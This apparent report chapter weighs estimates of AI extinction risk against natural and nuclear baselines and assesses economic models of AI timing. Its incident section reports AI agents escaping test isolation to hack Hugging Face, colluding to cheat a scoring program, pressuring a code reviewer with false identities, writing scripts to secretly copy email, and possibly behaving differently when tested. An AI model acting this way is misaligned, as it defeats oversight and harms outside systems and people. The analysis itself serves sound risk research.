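*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question from the 2023 survey, about how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The median doubled, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of the researchers in 2024 gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few more of them had chosen 5%.

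The headline question also has no time limit and covers outcomes other than extinction. Someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave people alive could answer 50% while putting the risk of extinction close to zero. Because the question is only about AI, its answers can't be used to calculate a ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk.

### Probabilities from people who build AI

Several current and former employees of AI companies have given higher numbers in personal statements rather than surveys. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

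*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without specifying a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is conditional on neither happening, so one can't average it with the others.

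Nanda and Irving gave their figures in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers don't claim their sample is representative. They approached people through their own contacts, safety researchers were overrepresented, and those who agreed to appear mainly had something to say.

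Some critics think companies gain from these warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and says they help the companies recruit. That incentive is a good reason to discount what the companies' employees say, but it doesn't explain the AI Impacts results. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in that survey, because their employers now publish less in the conferences and journals it draws on.

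### Wording, selection and track records

Question wording can change an answer enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the typical estimate was about a million times lower. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader suggested that percentages anchor people to numbers between 1 and 99, and asked whether the experts' estimates were also an artefact of the question format. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference.

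A ratio partly protects against the effect of wording, since the same wording applies to AI and to nuclear weapons. But if answering in percentages pushes every small number up towards 1%, it also brings the two estimates closer together, so the ratio would be larger than five without that effect.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the corresponding date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the same gap in the previous survey at more than 69 years. The risk from AI by 2100 depends partly on when such machines arrive, so estimates of that risk may also be unstable.

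Selection is a problem for every group. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's mean estimate was already 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023, although a small change in the question and the two years between the estimates may explain some of the difference.

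The objection that nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these is harder to answer. Forecasters can't learn from repeated extinctions as they do from repeated elections. The tournament's short-range results haven't shown whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. It is reasonable to refuse to give a number, but anyone who then calls the risk acceptable is still assuming that it is small. The practical answer is to check whether a conclusion holds across the whole range of estimates.

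### Thorstad's objection to the underlying argument

Estimates also lose support if people base them on a bad argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He uses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
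2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with faulty goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people in damaging ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but thinks the argument depends on a much stronger claim. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise want some power without wanting enough to disempower everyone. A faulty goal can also be harmless, such as valuing green tea slightly too much.

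Supporters of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One system was trained to reduce the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Thorstad replies that such examples come from simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible moral reasons. He also concludes that mathematical theorems about power-seeking don't establish the strong claim either.

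The GPT-4o example is weak evidence because a system can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else when it works alone for days. Incidents with recent agents are more direct evidence. But Thorstad's main point doesn't depend on the example. If he is right, supporters haven't justified steps 3 and 4, though both steps may still be true.

Carlsmith's own numbers show how much this matters. He gave the first four steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. They multiply to about 14%, and his final estimate was 5% by 2070, so the last two steps together had a probability of about 37%. Suppose that Thorstad persuades somebody to cut steps 3 and 4 to 10% each:

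0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.37 ≈ 0.2%

The result is less than a twentieth of Carlsmith's estimate but still about twice the looser upper bound on natural extinction risk for a whole century. If each of the two steps had a 1% probability, the result would be about 0.002%, roughly the risk from all known cosmic and volcanic hazards. Neither calculation includes the risk of people deliberately using AI to make a pathogen or start a war, because the argument covers only AI systems that seek power themselves.

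### The estimates against natural and inherited risk

The tournament is the best source for this comparison because it asked specifically about extinction. Over the 78 years its forecasts cover, the looser ceiling from the survival record is about 0.09%, and the near-certain ceiling is 0.56%. The superforecasters' own medians for natural causes, including disease, add up to about 0.006%. Nuclear weapons are the clearest inherited danger.

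Choosing a lowest credible estimate for AI is a matter of judgement. The lowest median of any group above is 0.088%, from the 16 superforecasters who best predicted the others' answers. Some individual answers were much lower. Excluding answers of exactly zero, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates a 5th percentile of 1.21 in 100 million a year, or about one in a million by 2100. The smallest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion by 2100.

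That last number isn't credible, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about colliders. Even one in a million allows little chance that the sceptic's reasoning is mistaken. The group median is therefore the more reasonable minimum, and the 5th percentile is a severe test.

| Estimate for AI, extinction by 2100 | Natural risk, by forecast (0.006%) | Natural risk, looser ceiling (0.09%) | Nuclear weapons, superforecasters (0.074%) | Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts (0.55%) |
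|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 3% | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Above | Above | Above | Below |
| Lowest group median, 0.088% | Above | About equal | Slightly above | Below |
| 5th percentile, 0.0001% | Below | Below | Below | Below |

The AI experts' median is also above the near-certain ceiling on natural risk, but the superforecasters' median is not. That ceiling is a very generous baseline, more than ninety times the natural risk that the superforecasters expected.

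Ord's figure and the AI Impacts median cover too broad a range of outcomes to go in the table. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is far above his estimates for both natural and nuclear risk. The LEAP figures don't fit in the table either, because they are for a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, which is much more likely than extinction. The LEAP panel puts the risk from AI well above the risk from all other dangers combined if AI progress is rapid, and below it if progress is slow.

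The baseline for inherited risk applies to the total risk a generation passes on, not to AI risk alone, so an estimate for AI has to be added to the estimates for other risks. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to 0.084%. For AI, adding 0.38% makes the total about five and a half times as large, adding 0.088% roughly doubles it, and adding one in a million raises it by about a thousandth.

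However, the superforecasters' 1% estimate for all causes includes more risk than the named causes account for. Subtracting 0.38% for AI leaves 0.62% for everything else. Adding AI's risk to that 0.62% raises the total by about 60%, or by only 14% if AI's risk is 0.088%. If an increase must exceed half of the previous level to count as unusual, only the first increase qualifies.

Any estimate of AI risk above zero exceeds a stricter baseline that allows no increase in risk, as long as nothing else becomes safer. An estimate of one in a million would exceed only the strictest limits. It would be about twelve times the asteroid test's threshold but below the 0.001% a century that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. The lowest group median for AI is still well above the natural risk that forecasters expect and slightly above their median for nuclear weapons.

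The very low estimates are little comfort to a company trying to build AGI. Some forecasters may have thought a disaster was unlikely even with AGI, while others may have thought nobody would build it before 2100. The superforecasters' median more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they had to assume that AGI would be built by then. That is higher than every figure in the table's headings and higher than the near-certain ceiling on natural risk.

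## What tests and incidents with AI systems add

In July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked external computer systems in two separate incidents, one at OpenAI and one at a British government institute. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. These incidents actually happened, whereas all estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are forecasts. But the agents were much less capable than the systems those forecasts are about.

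### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models and tried to isolate them from the internet while it tested how well they could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and gained internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data.

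OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

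California alleged in a November lawsuit against OpenAI that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. One agent's idea could reach hundreds of others, so these were not 700 independent failures. At least one agent declined to join and called the activity malicious.

The incident weakens one of Thorstad's replies to the argument that AI will seek power. He said the examples of systems pursuing faulty goals came from simple systems, but the incident involved advanced language models that took access nobody had given them because it helped with their task. His main objection still stands, since breaking into servers to pass a test is far from disempowering humanity. Someone who had cut steps 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument to 10% each might now double both, which would raise the result from 0.2% to about 0.8%,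 though the incident doesn't determine how large the increase should be.

### 122 test runs in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks. To measure the models' full abilities, staff gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

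| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

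These percentages are imprecise. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%, and 0 out of 44 with a rate of up to about 7%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The rates also apply only to these conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't explain all the misbehavior, because other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI can't say when they understood that their targets were real.

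A test can also make a model look safer than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and may then behave differently.

### How often such failures happen

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are included. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, so the four incidents amount to one in 120 million. In AISI's exercise, about one run in twelve included unsanctioned actions.

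The lowest rate is a poor measure of how agents behave when they have an opportunity, because the wider search included many tasks unrelated to security. A more useful rate would include only runs in which the agent could have reached an outside system, and would be reported with the safeguards that were on. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

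Nobody outside the AI companies has a complete count of incidents. Inc. Russia reports that California's lawsuit refers to at least 80 at OpenAI, which denies systematically neglecting safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

The count also depends on how loss of control is defined. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The email scripts would probably not meet that definition, but they could still be an early warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR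 urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

### From incidents to a probability of extinction

As with nuclear near misses, a count of AI incidents isn't enough to calculate an extinction risk. Researchers would need to know four things:

- how many incidents of a given severity occur for a given amount of use
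- how likely such an incident is to become a catastrophe
- how likely that catastrophe is to leave no survivors
- how all these figures change as AI improves.

The last problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because next year's agents may be able to do things that this year's can't, whereas a false alarm in 1995 threatened much the same kind of war as one in 1979. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would still be far short of extinction.

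In the fault-tree model, the chance of catastrophe from the next alarm after *n* harmless ones is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), but the count alone establishes little. If there were 80 harmless AI incidents in one year, the chance of catastrophe from the next would be 1 in 82, so another 80 incidents the following year would imply about one catastrophe. With 40,000 incidents a year, the chance would be 1 in 40,002, and another 40,000 would again imply about one. The number of incidents cancels out, so the alarming result comes from the formula's starting assumption that every probability of disaster is equally likely.

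The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it only slightly offsets the reasons to think the risk is rising. With the 10% cut-off used for natural extinction, one year without a catastrophe rules out only an annual risk above 90%.

Incidents are better evidence about what kind of risk AI poses. Unlike the wind and rust that damage a bridge, these agents searched for ways around their restrictions and shared what they found, so separate safeguards may fail together. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. If an agent that gets past the first barrier has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, all three fail 0.25% of the time, or 2,500 times as often. The possibility of such linked failures is a good reason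 not to estimate AI risk from the safety record of ordinary machines, but it doesn't establish that the risk of extinction is higher.

### What a "low" risk means without a number

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. In February it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, kept the "very low" rating, based on a comparison with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rated the risk "low".

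Anthropic had already raised the rating in its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, so Opus 5.5 did not cause the change. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents became public. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

The Opus 5.5 card's summary gives no probability for "low", and the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states likelihoods in words. The report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. If those words mean 5% and 60%, the remaining risk is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%. Both readings fit ordinary English. The first is twenty times the looser ceiling on natural extinction risk for a century, and the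 second is a fifth of that ceiling. Even with exact numbers the comparison would be rough, because a catastrophe need not cause extinction and the rating doesn't cover a century.

A change in the rating can be informative even without a number. If a baseline allows no increase in risk, we only need to know whether the risk has gone up. In August, Anthropic assessed the danger from its models as greater than it had in February. That assessment covers only one company's models, though, and a net-change baseline would also count any dangers those models reduced.

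Risks rated "low" can also add up across models. If "low" meant a 0.5% risk for each model and the industry released six such models a year, the total risk over ten years would be about 26%. At 0.01% per model, it would be about 0.6%.

Outside reviewers have partly supported the ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the August rating using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

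A second review, for which METR had much more access to internal data, considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had earlier concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for this danger.

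This agreement has some value, but the reviewers' "low" rating is hard to compare with a baseline for the same reason Anthropic's is. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the rating for Mythos 5.2, but writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

### Limited harm and failed safeguards

A sceptic can point out that the known harm was limited and that the agents worked under unusually permissive conditions. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident didn't affect customer data or service availability, and it claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that no bank had suffered such an incident by late November.

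The incidents also led to safety measures. AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that use the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Aviation similarly became safer as engineers learned from accidents and near misses.

The first reason for worry is that people missed warnings. CyberScoop reported in August that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. According to Fortune's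 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their investigation can't establish what went wrong earlier.

Another safeguard failed outside any security test. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping people make biological weapons didn't run on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the lapse the most serious disclosure in the August report. A setting meant only for employees had turned off both the filters and the logging, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

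Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly malicious use, but it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. In its February risk report, the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. This hidden flaw lasted eleven months and was the kind that Ord and colleagues warned about in safety arguments for particle colliders.

The sceptic's comparison with aviation works only if small failures come before large ones and people fix their causes in time. The incidents of 2026 gave some warning, but by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. In AISI's most serious case, the last safeguard was a person who refused to approve the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert, not on a technical barrier that could reliably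 stop a more capable agent.

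## Whether AI would lower the other risks

An AI developer could admit that its systems carry a serious risk and still argue that later generations would be safer with them. In effect, the developer would be applying the net-change baseline to AI. McAleese expects a well-aligned superintelligence to be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

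On this argument, the transition to advanced AI is a step risk, meaning one that is run once. Taking it can be worthwhile if it reduces state risks, such as those from nuclear arsenals, that would otherwise keep accumulating.

### How long a one-time risk takes to pay off

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% a century without AI. With AI, people face a 5% risk once, during the transition, and 0.5% a century afterwards. The chances of having avoided a catastrophe after *n* centuries are:

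Without AI: 0.98^*n*

With AI: 0.95 × 0.995^*n*

The two chances of survival are equal when *n* = ln 0.95 ÷ ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995), or about 3.4 centuries. Before then, humanity is more likely to have survived without AI. The table also covers cases where AI lowers the later risk less, or not at all.

| Centuries after the transition | Without AI | With AI, later risk 0.5% | With AI, later risk 1.5% | With AI, later risk still 2% |
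|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| 3.4 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 70.2% | 63.4% |

If AI lowers the later risk only from 2% to 1.5%, it would take ten centuries to make up for the risk of the transition, and if the later risk stays at 2%, it never would. Even an AI that removed every other danger would take about two and a half centuries.

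Published estimates give a wide range of break-even times. Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, and his figures for all other risks come to about 7% a century, so if AI eliminated those other risks, it would take about 150 years to offset the risk from AI. The superforecasters' medians give about 50 years if AI removes all the risk they didn't attribute to it, but about 350 years if it removes only the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

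If AI also created a state risk of 1.5% per century after the transition, the total risk in the example would return to 2% per century and the benefit would disappear.

### Why growth might make the world safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect later risk to fall. Its simplest model contains only state risk, which means that the annual hazard depends on the level of technology. The total risk then depends on how long people spend at each level. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total risk as long as the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. A catastrophe is also certain if all progress stops, because people then live with the current hazard forever.

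In a second model, the world could become safe as people grow richer. New technology lets people consume more but also raises the hazard, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some have proposed for pollution.

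The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by more than half. In a simulation that meets this condition, the long-run chance of survival from about today is 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. But the simulation sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year to match the Stern Review's figure, which was itself an assumption.

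The planner in this model maximises the discounted welfare of present and future people. At the simulation's discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 14% of the same benefit today. Safety therefore improves mainly because later people are rich, and this does not require anyone to care much about the distant future.

The model only weakly supports building advanced AI quickly, because its main result is about speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures improve at their old pace reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI could resemble that example if its capabilities improved faster than people's ability to control it.

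The main result is also about state risk. If each new technology carries a fixed step risk, faster progress only brings the same dangers forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. According to a passage from the revision that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can have an upper limit if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally. These results count against stopping all technological progress forever, but they don't determine how fast AI should advance.

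### Thorstad's doubts about a fall in risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines what a high present risk implies for the value of reducing it. His simplest model assumes that the risk of extinction stays at *r* per century and that every century people survive is equally valuable. The expected number of future centuries is then:

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, humanity can expect to survive another four centuries at a risk of 20%, and 999 at 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Reducing it by one percentage point is worth half a century at a starting risk of 2%, but only a twentieth of a century at 20%. When the risk is high and stays high, people who escape one catastrophe will probably face another soon.

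The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 1% instead, the same reduction is worth 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1% but the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, it is worth 0.4. So someone who thinks present risk is high can conclude that reducing it is enormously valuable only if they also expect the risk to fall sharply soon.

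Thorstad finds little evidence for such a fall in risk. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they rarely explain how this would reduce the risk enough. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but a hostile superintelligence or a group spreading an engineered disease might also reach a nearby colony.

He takes the Kuznets curve more seriously, but objects that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the main threats come from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. In the 2024 model the hazard depends on technology, so the objection about consumption no longer applies, but the model still assumes that a planner chooses the best policy.

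Real governments have weaker incentives, because each country receives only part of the benefit of making the world safer. In a lecture on extinction risk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh discusses how this problem and harms passed to later generations lead to underinvestment. AI could make things worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a case in which an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger from growth, so nobody takes the precautions that would reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner warned in 2020 that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth sharply raised the risk and safety research soon brought diminishing returns.

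The net-risk argument depends on AI being able to end the dangerous period, a possibility Thorstad leaves open. McAleese expects AI to do this partly because he defines an aligned superintelligence as a system that is not a source of risk and can prevent every other catastrophe. This definition describes success but is not evidence that people would achieve it. AI could plausibly help in some ways, such as by speeding up vaccine development, but nobody has observed a system reducing extinction risk on the scale the argument requires. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time general AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because nearly general systems could spread bioweapons or set off a major war.

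A large fall in later risk would also make a safe transition more valuable. At a later risk of 0.5% a century, humanity can expect another 199 centuries, so each percentage point of risk during the transition shortens that expected future by about two centuries. At 2% a century, the loss is only about half a century. There is therefore more reason to take precautions before building AI if it would make the future much safer.

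### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. In the paper's model, a planner chooses how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The longer the planner uses it, the richer people become if they survive.

As a simplified example of the model, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Another year of this is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that this ratio was about five in the United States in 2019. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so the ratio rises until it reaches ten and the planner stops.

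How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar, the planner continues for about 50 years and accepts a total extinction risk of about 40%. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, the planner stops after about six years, having accepted a total risk of 6%. Bostrom reports that Jones's own results are similarly sensitive to this assumption.

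The acceptable risk also rises greatly if AI reduces deaths from other causes, because Jones's utilitarian planner then weighs the lives AI could end against the lives it would save as well as the money it would bring. The planner considers only total welfare, so the model doesn't show whether the people who bear the risk receive a fair share of the benefits.

### Bostrom's calculation for people already alive

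Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people who exist now. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, better medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch increases average life expectancy when:

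(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

In that model, people either launch now or never launch. When Bostrom lets them wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It tends to be short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life before it.

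He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system before releasing it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests give useful information during the pause, the launch date should depend on the results.

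The best delay is much longer if the goal is the survival of later generations. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% risk of extinction, each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and a successful launch ends all other existential risks. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in launch risk outweighs the chance that humanity goes extinct during that year.

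- For existing people, who on Bostrom's assumption have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the best time is after about nine years, when the launch risk is about 19%.
- For someone who cares only about humanity's survival and puts the other existential risks at 2% a century, it is after about 53 years, when the launch risk is about 0.2%.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Both calculations use the same AI system and the same rate of safety progress. The results differ because many people will die within a decade, while humanity probably won't.

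In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But in a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall. The paper can show that many people alive today would gain from an early launch, but since it gives later generations no weight, it can't show that it would be acceptable to endanger them for that gain.

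### Delay as the alternative

Comparing AI now with no AI at all leaves out the option of building it later. In the break-even example, ten more years of the higher state risk lower the chance of survival by only about 0.15 percentage points. A ten-year delay therefore lowers the total risk if it cuts AI risk from 5% to less than about 4.85%.

McAleese roughly estimates that each year of research on controlling AI would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point, from a starting level of 50%. Using Ord's figures, he puts the natural risk during a year of delay at 0.0001%. Ord's estimates for all dangers other than AI add up to about 0.07% a year, still far less than one percentage point.

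The case for delaying AI is weaker if safety research has diminishing returns, or if another dangerous technology arrives before AI could help defend against it. McAleese gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples of such technologies.

Delay reduces AI risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger systems. Each system creates a state risk for as long as it operates, and building a stronger one creates a step risk. Slowing down without doing more safety research adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged.

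Gan's numerical example covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of people permanently losing control. Gan caps the monthly risk at around 1% and the delay to any stage of development at one year, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

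The unprotected final system would carry about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve that risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the company's computing power. One plan that can meet both limits is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule from the start. In the example, computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can therefore keep to that schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for customers and more safety research.

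If all the spare computing power goes to safety, this plan has a total risk of 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures hold even when safety research is just productive enough to satisfy both limits. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate how a delay could work but don't show that it would.

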